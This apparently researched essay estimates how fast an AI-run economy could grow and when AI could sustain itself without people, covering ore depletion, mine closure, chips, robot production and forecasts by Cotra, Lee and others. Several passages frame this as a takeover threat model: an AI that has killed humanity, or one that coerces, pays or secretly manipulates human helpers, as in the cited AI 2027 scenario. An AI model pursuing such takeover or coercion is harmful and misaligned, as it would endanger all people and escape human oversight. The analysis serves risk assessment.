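The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. A toy economy with invented numbers shows how to find it. The economy has one mine and one factory, and the same kind of machine works in both:

- a machine in the mine digs 90 tonnes of ore a year;
- a machine in the factory builds one new machine a year, from 10 tonnes of ore;
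- 10% of all machines wear out each year.

With 100 machines, the best split is 10 in the mine and 90 in the factory. The ten dig 900 tonnes of ore a year, exactly enough for 90 new machines. Ten machines wear out each year, so the net gain is 80, a growth rate of 0.80 per year. Any other split leaves some ore or some factory machines unused. New machines start building others immediately, so the total doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.80 = 0.87 years, or about ten months.

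If the ore grade halves, each new machine takes 20 tonnes of ore. The economy has to keep 18 of its 100 machines in the mine, and growth falls to 0.72. More generally, if each machine takes *k* times as much ore as at first, the growth rate is:

*g = 1 ÷ (1 + k/9) − 0.1*

Growth falls slowly as *k* rises because the mine starts with only a tenth of the machines. Growth would stop only if each new machine needed 81 times as much ore. But if the mine closed, the factory would have no ore, and the number of machines would shrink by 10% a year.

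### Binder's results

Binder models 398 sectors of the American economy instead of two. Input-output tables record what each sector buys from the others, and other official statistics give the value of its buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. He then adds the cost of replacing the workers. In his central case, a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people by running day and night. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers.

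The table shows how the growth rate per year changes as he adds each complication.

| Complication added | Emergency utilisation | Round-the-clock running |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The last row corresponds to doubling times of about 14 and 9 months. Under emergency utilisation, every plant works day and night, as in a war, but still stops for maintenance and tool changes. Round-the-clock running allows no stops, which real plants could not manage because grinding mills, for example, have to stop for relining. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

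American industry doesn't seem unusual. With coarser data, free labour and ordinary working hours, Binder gets 0.54 for the United States and between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France) for most other rich countries. He estimates that growth at emergency utilisation would fall to about 0.32 if people kept consuming part of the output, but an AI that had outlived humanity would not have to supply that consumption.

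Expensive robots would slow growth but not stop it. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for the other complications. Binder values a robot's work at about $260,000 a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. The million-dollar prototype that Timothy B. Lee imagines would take almost four years to pay for itself, which is a long time for a machine that needs repair every few days.

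In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that a robot economy would keep today's production methods. Such an economy would not need offices, drivers' cabs or staff lunches at mining companies. It could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because there is little reason to build a machine to last 30 years when the economy doubles every year. These and other changes raise his central estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings from removing people. His upper limits for cheaper equipment came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

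#### The time it takes to open a mine

Binder assumes short delays, averaging one month for equipment and six months for structures, whereas a copper mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Part 3 gives mining its own start-up delay, but assumes that AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and cut the rest to roughly a third.

Delays slow growth much more than poor ore does in a fast-growing economy, because each mine has to supply the much larger economy that will exist when it opens. In the toy economy, growth falls from 0.80 to 0.42 if machines sent to the mine take five years to start producing, but only to 0.72 if the ore grade halves. An AI could use scrap metal while it waited and would have no permits to apply for, but it would still have to drill, strip away barren rock and build a concentrator. No one has yet shown that robots can do all of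 that work.

### Poorer ore

Miners generally take the best accessible ore first. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, according to Binder. He cites a study of Chilean copper mines in which grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 and energy use rose by 46%.

Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the grade, because halving the grade doubles the rock to be processed. He cites Fizaine and Court, who found a weaker relationship across 34 metals, but they included smelting, which needs the same inputs whatever the grade because the concentrate is the same. He also cites Koppelaar and Koppelaar, who looked at mining and milling alone and found a stronger relationship, because miners have to grind poorer ore more finely.

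The table applies the rule to copper, using Binder's ore grades and equipment figures. The ore column assumes that the concentrator recovers 90% of the copper, and the last column assumes that the economy grows at 0.59 per year from its present size.

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne | Time to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.50% | 222 t | 1.0× | – |
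| Twice | 0.37% | 300 t | 1.4× | 1.2 years |
| Five times | 0.25% | 444 t | 2.0× | 2.7 years |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 741 t | 3.3× | 3.9 years |

For the first several doublings, Binder multiplies the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc by 2 to 3, and that for iron and other ores by about 1.5. He estimates that these increases together would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year. From a starting rate of 0.79, that would lengthen each doubling by about eight days. The rows for metals in his results add up to only about 0.01, so his estimate is probably cautious. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only to 0.75, because these mines are a small part of the economy.

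Binder may also overstate how much copper growth would require. He writes that nearly all the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, but S&P Global puts the in-use stock at only a little over 450 million. On Binder's figure, an economy ten times larger would need another 7,200 million tonnes, more than the 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes he estimates could still be mined. On S&P Global's figure, it would need about 4,000 million more, which might just be available.

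Falling ore grades could matter more for labour than for growth. In an economy ten times the size of today's, crushers, mills and pumps would handle over three times as much ore for each tonne of copper. If wear rises in proportion to the ore handled, so does repair work, which is the job machines do worst.

#### The mineralogical barrier

The rule that halving the grade doubles the rock needed fails for very poor ore. In copper ore, most of the copper is in separate mineral grains, which a concentrator can free by grinding and then float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of other minerals, and grinding cannot free them. A plant would have to decompose the whole rock chemically, using perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that there is little material between these two types. Geologists call this gap the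 mineralogical barrier, and for copper it lies at a grade of roughly 0.1%.

Binder estimates that conventional plants stop being practical when ore contains about 0.2% copper, so the ore in the last row of the table is already too poor for them. A growing economy could be down to ore that poor in less than four years. His multipliers therefore describe a short period of growth, after which the economy would have to use much less copper.

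Aluminium is the obvious replacement for copper. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and has no such barrier. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours, so replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper that the world mines in a year would take about 170 terawatt-hours, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. An AI might find it harder to protect the smelters from power cuts than to supply this electricity.

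The seabed is another possible source of metal. Lumps of rock in one part of the Pacific hold about 230 million tonnes of copper, equal to ten years of current mine output, and an even larger tonnage of nickel. Collecting them takes no drilling or blasting, two jobs that are hard to automate on land. But the collecting vehicles would work four to six kilometres down, where a burst hose would be even harder to reach than on land.

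### Why fuel matters more than metal

Most of the slowdown from depletion in Binder's model comes from oil and gas. If extracting them took five times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. The same increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower it only to 0.78. Oil and gas is a far larger industry than metal mining, and burned fuel, unlike most metal, can't be recycled.

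Binder estimates that doubling the world's buildings and equipment would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels of oil that remain. There isn't enough oil to multiply them by five. Coal would last much longer, but miners would have to go deeper for it. Surface mines in Wyoming and Montana produce 29 tonnes of coal per miner-hour, compared with 2.4 tonnes in the underground mines of Appalachia. An AI that relied on coal would therefore have to move from surface mining, which machines do best, to underground mining, which they do much less well.

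Electricity could replace most of this fuel. At the costs expected in 2030, the growth rate in Binder's model is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night, so a solar economy that ran round the clock would need more batteries and would probably grow more slowly.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that producing 30 times the world's present GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. Binder's own appendix supports this for oil and very nearly for copper. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, an economy would grow thirtyfold in about six years, so the dispute is about whether it could switch from oil and copper to electricity and aluminium in that time.

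### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a simpler estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They asked how quickly robots could double in number if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies.

One estimate starts with the value that American manufacturers add in a year. Their buildings and equipment are worth about twice as much, so factories would take about two years to produce their own value in new factories. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less.

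In the same analysis, a $100,000 humanoid robot that did six times the work of a labourer on $40,000 a year would earn back its cost in five months. Having to build new factories, and build them quickly, would lengthen this to one or two years. Not having to pay human engineers and managers might then halve that time.

Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, although Davidson and Hadshar write at the end of the note that doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years". Over a decade, robots that doubled every year would multiply about a thousandfold, while those that doubled every three years would multiply about tenfold.

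The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him and a colleague for suggesting the factory method. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate also has no separate mining sector. They expect energy, not raw materials, to limit how many robots the Earth could eventually support, but they do not model the supply of either.

### Machines that make their own parts

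Binder's economy can make everything it uses because his tables cover a whole country's industry. A smaller system might not be able to. Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts and materials that a self-copying system can produce. Engineers were studying it decades before the current debate about AI.

In the summer of 1980, NASA and an engineering-education society brought a team to the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) reports the results. The team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Using only local materials, the factory would build a copy of itself, and the copy would build more. The chapter on this factory, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), also covers automated mining, maintenance and repair.

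The Santa Clara team thought closure plausible but did not prove it. Proving it would require listing every distinct part in the factory, down to the screws and springs, and showing that the factory could make enough of each. Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA memorandum from the same period, also treated closure as a central problem and outlined a 20-year development programme. Engineers disagreed sharply about the idea, which had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters", according to a remark repeated by Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The Santa Clara team wanted a lunar factory operating early in the twenty-first century, but nobody has built one.

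High closure is much less useful without a supplier. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of its own mass. Each copy needs only four tonnes of deliveries from Earth. If those deliveries end, the factory cannot finish a single copy, and it stops working once a part it cannot make wears out.

For that reason, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with equipment that cannot fully copy itself and increasing its closure over time. People would operate the machines remotely at first. With as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years, the industry would grow to 156 tonnes and 60 humanoid robots, or on faster assumptions to as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. If all 12 tonnes arrived at the start, the industry's mass would double roughly every 5.4 years in the first case and every 1.7 years in the second. An AI could follow the same plan on Earth if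 people supplied the parts its machines could not yet make, which they could not do if it had already killed them.

### What a copper mine would have to make

A mine on Earth also has closure problems. The table gives rough yearly needs for a mine that produces 100,000 tonnes of copper from 0.6% ore, moves 55.5 million tonnes of rock and runs 25 large trucks. It assumes 0.3 kg of explosive per tonne of rock, 0.7 kg of grinding steel and 30 g of collector (a flotation chemical) per tonne of ore, and six new tyres per truck. Actual mines vary widely.

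| Input | Yearly need | Main ingredients | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 17,000 t | Ammonia, nitric acid, fuel oil | Cutting machines, in softer rock |
| Grinding steel | 13,000 t | Scrap or new steel | Rollers that crush the ore |
| Collector | 600 t | Alcohol, sulphur compounds, alkali | Dissolving some ores in acid |
| Tyres | 150 | Rubber, carbon black, steel wire | Rails or steel tracks |
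| Spare parts | Thousands of kinds | Steel, rubber, copper, electronics | Stripping idle machines |

Steel grinding balls are the easiest to supply, since a small steelworks could make them from scrap. Explosives require a chemical industry. Ammonia plants can get their nitrogen from air and their hydrogen from water or natural gas, but they also need compressors and catalysts. Another plant turns the ammonia into nitric acid, using a platinum-rhodium gauze. The mine would also need detonators, many of which now contain a chip.

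Tyres are harder to supply than you would expect from their number, because large mining tyres contain a lot of natural rubber, most of which comes from trees in South-East Asia that workers tap by hand. A chemical plant can make a similar rubber from oil or gas. Conveyors could replace some of the trucks, but their belts also need rubber.

Spare parts have the most variety. An AI could begin by stripping the world's roughly 149,000 mine trucks for parts, and a mine with 25 trucks would take a long time to use them up. Eventually the AI would have to make bearings, seals, hoses and power electronics to the right size and quality. It could reduce the variety by designing one simple truck with as few different parts as possible, as the lunar planners would have had to do.

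Input-output tables can easily hide this kind of problem because they record each sector's purchases in dollars. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, although it grows almost no natural rubber and produces no new gallium. The world produces both, so this hardly affects his growth rate. But an AI that controlled only some of the world's industry could have plenty of machinery and still lack an essential input.

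### The assumption of full automation

All of these growth rates depend on machines being able to do every job in the chain, as Binder acknowledges. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He grants that they may be right, but says this is a claim about technology, not economics. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), an interview with Binder, thinks the analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

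Other growth models are also limited by assuming full automation from the start. The economists Trammell and Korinek, for example, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research.

The models show that neither ore nor capital would prevent growth for the first few doublings, but they cannot show whether a robot could change a burst hose. They measure a task's importance by its share of costs, which works when the task becomes more expensive but not when nobody can do it. In the toy economy, doubling the cost of ore lowers growth from 0.80 to 0.72. If the mine needs one repair that no machine can make, and nobody is left to make it, growth drops to −0.10.

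Binder answers the objection in a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. That would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, which he thinks would probably be enough time to automate the remaining tasks. This is a good answer for an economy that still has people, but an AI that had killed everyone would have no freed workers, so it could be stopped even if only one task in a thousand still needed human labour.

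Economic history gives some support to both sides. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened to American businesses if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had kept improving. They found that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for tasks that are already automated therefore add little while other tasks hold production back. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* nevertheless concludes that rapid partial automation could bring a short surge in growth.

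Binder also argues directly that machines can do the manual work. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He concludes that robots mainly lack good control, which AI would supply. The prostheses are good evidence that skilled work does not need a sensitive hand. But the people wearing them could repair them, and could usually brace them with the rest of the body and use their other hand to help. Engineers also designed many nuclear workshops around their manipulators, whereas nobody designed today's excavators for robots to repair.

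### Would chips run short before ore?

Binder's critics have argued more about chips than about mining. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), semiconductor manufacturing is the most precise manufacturing process. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* accepts that AI could do the engineering 100 to 1,000 times faster, but says physical limits would remain. The machines that print the finest patterns take 12 to 18 months to deliver, and their maker depends on specialised suppliers with limits of their own. Chip factories also need technicians to repair their equipment. Much of that equipment has only one use, unlike a general machine tool, and *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* treats such specialised hardware as an obstacle to redirecting industry quickly.

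Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's physical capital to hold the economy back, and that building more factories could compensate for long waits. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output. He separately argues that long delivery times often reflect a queue of orders rather than the time it takes to build a machine. But he concedes that he hasn't studied chips in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is quite possible, since his tables group the most advanced processors with much simpler chips.

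The answer depends partly on how much computing it takes to replace each worker. Binder's central figure comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be off by a factor of 100 either way. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, replacing one worker would take about eight servers, costing over $3 million. He agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the cost to fall quickly.

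Chip-making and mining limit an AI economy in different ways. ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* includes the views that chip supply will be the "ultimate chokehold on AI" and that chip factories are highly automated and need little labour. A mine needs far less precision but much more heavy repair work in dirt and bad weather. AI might therefore be able to run a chip factory before it can run a copper mine, yet find it harder to double the number of chip factories than the number of mines.

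A growing AI population without people would run out of existing chips well before scrap copper, so chips would probably become the more urgent problem. It could ease the shortage by making older kinds of chip, which do not need the most advanced printing machines but use more electricity for the same work.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats mining as part of chip production, a cycle in which robots dig the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them. Once scrap and stored parts ran out, each cycle would take as long as its slowest stage. Even if the chip factories were automated, the AI would then still have to wait for the mine, or for whichever of the mine's suppliers still needed human labour.

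## Forecasts of when human labour could be dispensed with

The growth models do not specify when machines will be able to do every job, and forecasters' dates are decades apart. The most detailed argument about the date is the 2026 exchange between Cotra and Lee, who disagree more about robots than about AI's intelligence. Lee would not be surprised if AI were intelligent enough to sustain itself within ten years, but he doubts that it would have the robots to do the work.

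### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everybody in early 2036, AI could probably keep going for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at under 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

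Cotra expects AI to take over the work soon after it becomes able to do it. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and they could take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly. She also expects earlier AI systems to be running much of the industry by then, so newer ones could quickly replace them.

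This argument is more convincing for chip designers than for mines. Only about 4 to 5% of the world's mine trucks are driverless, eighteen years after the first commercial ones. An AI company could buy a copper mine to speed up automation, but it would still have to widen the roads and replace equipment while the mine kept producing.

Lee bases his scepticism on years of writing about robots. Six years before the exchange, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that making them reliable took a lot of work, that people still had to maintain them and that profit margins were thin.

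Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether he would trust a trend if everybody agreed the bodies were good enough and output doubled each year, from 1,000 robots to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee agreed that manufacturing would then be predictable, but said a robot whose elbow motor failed every week would still not be worth buying.

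The numbers in Cotra's question fit his forecast fairly well. If output starts at 1,000 and doubles every year, total production takes about 17 years to reach 100 million and 20 to reach a billion. If output starts at 50,000, roughly the number of humanoids that factories are making in 2026, it takes 11 and 14 years. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether today's humanoids count as the start of the trend, which Cotra identified as a reason for their disagreement.

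Lee also doubts that AIs would have all the knowledge they needed. If everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment. Experiments would be slow for rare jobs such as relining a mill.

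Cotra said she would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years. The robot tests of late 2026 showed rapid improvement instead. Lee said he would move his date earlier if humanoid robots became numerous, cheap and easy to repair. Shipments have risen and prices have fallen, but manufacturers publish too little about breakdowns to tell whether repairs are getting easier.

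### Other forecasts

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach her thresholds of adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, around 2031. The resulting AIs would probably learn new skills, including those needed for mining, from far less data.

She then expects AI production, meaning everything from mines and power plants to finished chips, to pass the same three thresholds. This would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Her ten-year forecast for self-sufficiency leaves about five years for that work. Production supremacy, the point at which people would only get in the way of any physical goal, such as mining ore, would come well after bare self-sufficiency.

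Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives similar dates. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* ("SWE" is software engineering) summarises his forecasts. His median for parity in AI research is early 2031. His median for parity in both the AI production chain, including mines and factories, and military conflict is late 2034, less than four years later. He gives a 17% chance of reaching this second milestone by the end of 2028.

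These forecasts change quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and called his guesses unstable. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Both men were responding mainly to progress in coding, which is weak evidence of how soon a robot could repair a crusher.

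Kokotajlo has also described a future in which governments deliberately slow AI down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with him, write that even in this future only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. That would still be about 27 million people. Some of them might have jobs that machines could do, so the economy might need fewer people than that.

Surveys specifically about self-sufficient AI are hard to find. The published dates come from a few people who follow each other's work, so their agreement on the mid-2030s is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

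### How many people would still be needed

AI might need very few people long before it could do without everyone. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

She thinks it plausible that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human helpers, like the workers in a nearly automatic factory who pick things up and put them down. Lee thinks the number would stay much higher, because every scattered site like his Chilean mine would need somebody present. He is unsure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

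His argument amounts to a multiplication:

*people needed = number of sites × people at each site*

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five workers. Globaia's map of the AI supply chain has 109 stages, so if each stage had ten sites, each with one person always on duty, the total would be 5,450 workers. With 100 workers at each site, it would be 109,000. The true figure could be far higher because each stage has its own suppliers, but staffing scattered sites is not enough by itself to bring the total to tens of millions.

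Lee is describing a modern civilisation with all its products. An AI population that stayed the same size could use far fewer sites, and might get its copper from scrap. It could also send crews from mine to mine, as relining contractors already travel between plants. If a mine ran for 30 days before it needed a person, and each visit took two days including travel, one crew could cover at most 15 mines. A mine that ran for only a day would need its own crew. Today's mines are much closer to the one-day case, which supports Lee for now.

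### People instead of robots

Cotra says that in assessing the risk of an AI takeover, it matters a lot whether the AI needs a million people or a thousand. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, it might not bother to replace them, because it could rely on willing defectors or on people it paid, persuaded or coerced.

Paying miners would require the least change from ordinary life. They already dig copper without knowing who will use it, and many would have no reason to ask whether a person or an AI had ordered it. Cotra also considers manipulation and coercion, perhaps in secret, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where a hostile AI gets people to build the infrastructure it needs.

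Human helpers would create problems that robots would not. They need food, housing and medicine, which other workers or machines would have to provide. They can also strike, as Syama's workers did in 2020, or sabotage equipment. In a small workforce, each person could disrupt more of the production, but the AI could more easily watch or reward them all. Lee hopes people would refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece. He accepts that a society run this way could work in theory, at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

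An AI that relied on human helpers could not kill everyone without stopping its mines. But its dependence would protect only the people it needed and the people who supplied them.

At Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human labour before it replaces it. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each worker, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This requires better AI but no better robots, so it could start earlier. They estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold:

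| Source of the gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× |
| Better-run organisations | 3× |
| More people in manual jobs, as AI takes over office work | 2× |
| **Total, rounded down** | **10×** |

Output per worker would rise only about sixfold, because having more people in manual jobs would raise total output but not output per worker. If 30 million people sustain AI today, a sixfold gain would reduce the number needed to 5 million without any new robots.

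The estimate is rough because it comes partly from wage gaps and gaps between average firms and the best ones. Some of those gaps reflect better equipment or, in mining, richer ore, which advice can't provide. AI guidance would probably help most with diagnosis. A labourer with an earpiece could be told which hose had failed and how to release the pressure safely, but would still need hands-on practice to learn how a bolt feels just before it snaps.

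Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common, people do odd jobs throughout the AI industry, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. Headcounts would then be a poor measure of dependence on human labour, because some workers might be kept on out of habit, while a whole mine could need a few explosives workers to stay open.

### Extrapolating from driverless trucks

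Haulage is one of the few mining jobs that has been automated for long enough to extrapolate from. Growth was slow at first. Caterpillar's first fleets started work in 2013, and nine years later its system ran on just over 550 trucks (Caterpillar, *Milestone*, 2022). GlobalData counted only 476 driverless trucks from all makers in May 2020, twelve years after the first commercial use, and 769 a year later, according to Mining Technology. S&P Global (2023) reported nearly 1,600 by May 2023.

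It then grew at about 25% a year until July 2024, by 84% in the next year and by 48% in the year after that. Starting from the 5,684 trucks that GlobalData counted in July 2026, the table shows when half, and then all, of the world's roughly 149,000 mine trucks would be driverless if each of these growth rates continued.

| Pace | Period it comes from | Half driverless | All driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
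| 84% a year | July 2024 to July 2025 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 48% a year | July 2025 to July 2026 | 2033 | 2034 |
| 25% a year | May 2023 to July 2024 | 2038 | 2041 |
| 6% a year | Outside China, July 2025 to July 2026 | 2070 | 2082 |
| 1,852 trucks a year | July 2025 to July 2026 | 2063 | 2103 |

Growth has already slowed from 84% a year. Another year at that rate would have brought the total to about 7,050 trucks by July 2026. The number of trucks added each year has barely changed, from 1,752 to 1,852, so the recent data fit steady additions at least as well as exponential growth. The two assumptions give dates for a fully driverless fleet that are almost 70 years apart.

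Replacement cycles also limit how fast the fleet can change. If a truck lasts ten years, the world's mines buy about 15,000 replacements a year. If the driverless fleet grew 84% a year, they would have to add more than 16,000 driverless trucks in the third year. They could do that by scrapping trucks early or converting them, as Roy Hill did with 78. If mines converted none but bought only driverless trucks from now on, the change would take nearly ten years.

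Chinese coal mines show how fast a working technology can spread. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report in *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* that the country's open-pit coal mines had 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 and over 4,000 five years later. That is a doubling about every 11 months. The government was pushing mines to automate, and foreign companies had already used such trucks commercially for twelve years.

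Mines would still need miners if all their trucks were driverless, since automating haulage removed only 184 of the 1,000 jobs in the earlier example. The adoption of driverless trucks is more useful as a guide to how a later invention might spread. If a capable repair robot went on sale in 2030 and spread at the same pace as the trucks, it would be doing 4 to 5% of the work it could do by 2048. At the growth rate seen in Chinese coal mines, it might reach that share in the mid-2030s.

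### Building the robots and the mines

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) expect nearly unlimited demand for robots if they suddenly became able to do most manual work. But they point out that robots are physical objects and cannot be copied like software. Makers would need new factories and more components.

The table gives estimates of how long it would take to build up ten million humanoids, the number in the earlier example of an AI population. The estimates start from the beginning of 2026 and assume output of 50,000 that year. The last row uses the pace of the most recent doubling of the world's robots, which Forethought says took six years, although that figure covers robots of every kind.

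| Output doubles every | If robots never wear out | If each robot lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 years | 8 years |
| 2 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| 6 years | 28 years | 41 years |

When output doubles every year, short robot lifespans hardly delay growth in the total number of robots, because most of the robots are always new. Short lifespans matter much more when growth is slow.

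Opening new mines could take longer than producing the robots. A copper mine commonly takes more than a decade to open. Suppose, as an invented example, that one takes 16 years: eight to find and drill the deposit, three for engineering studies, two for permits and three for construction. Ignoring permits would save only two years. Binder assumes that AI would also cut the time for the other stages to about a third, which would reduce the total in this example to just under five years.

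Part of that reduction is plausible because mining companies spend years waiting for investors or better prices. The physical work is harder to shorten, since concrete has to cure and an underground tunnel advances only a few metres with each blast. An AI could save more time by starting with a deposit that people have already drilled and studied. It would then need only the three years for construction, or one year under Binder's assumption.

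Many of these steps can overlap. In a fast case, robots that can do a mine's repairs arrive in 2030, output doubles every year and reaches the ten-million total by the end of 2033, and new mines open in under five years. Mining without people could then begin around 2035, just within Cotra's ten years.

In a slower case, the robots arrive in 2035, output doubles every two years and new mines take 14 years to develop, so the first would open in about 2049. Taking over existing mines would bring the date forward to the early 2040s. Even the slower case is decades earlier than Lee's median. But both cases assume a date for the first capable repair robot, which cannot be derived from any of the observed rates.

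### How earlier forecasts turned out

GlobalData's forecast for driverless trucks was too low, even though the trucks were already in use. In 2025, Mining Technology reported that GlobalData expected the world's fleet to reach close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The fleet passed that number by July 2026, more than four years early. The forecast implied growth of only about 5% a year, after growth of 84% the year before. GlobalData may have relied too heavily on announced orders, such as the 360 trucks that Fortescue is buying from the manufacturer Liebherr by 2030.

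The China National Coal Association, by contrast, overestimated how quickly automation would spread. It expected China to have more than 5,000 automated mining trucks by the end of 2025 and 10,000 by 2026, according to The Express Tribune. An official from the association told Chen and colleagues that open-pit coal mines had just over 4,000 in 2025. GlobalData's figure for China in July 2026 was below 5,000, though it may be incomplete.

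Well-known forecasts about self-driving cars were mostly too early. In 2016 Ford planned to have fully autonomous cars carrying paying passengers by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo did succeed, but Lee recalls that its software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago and that nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A car that meets 100 difficult situations a day would fail about once a day at 99% and about four times a year at 99.99%, but a short demonstration might not reveal the difference.

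Brooks, the roboticist who is sceptical about robot hands, adds that getting a product to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He writes that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support will simply appear. Starship's slow spread fits his view well. Chinese coal mines fit it less well, although they could draw on a large truck industry and strong government support.

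Greenblatt and Kokotajlo brought their forecast dates forward because AI learned to write software faster than they expected, so the self-driving record is not a good reason to push every AI forecast back. A mine without people would need both better software and machines that last through years of heavy work. Forecasters have recently been too cautious about software and often too optimistic about such machines.
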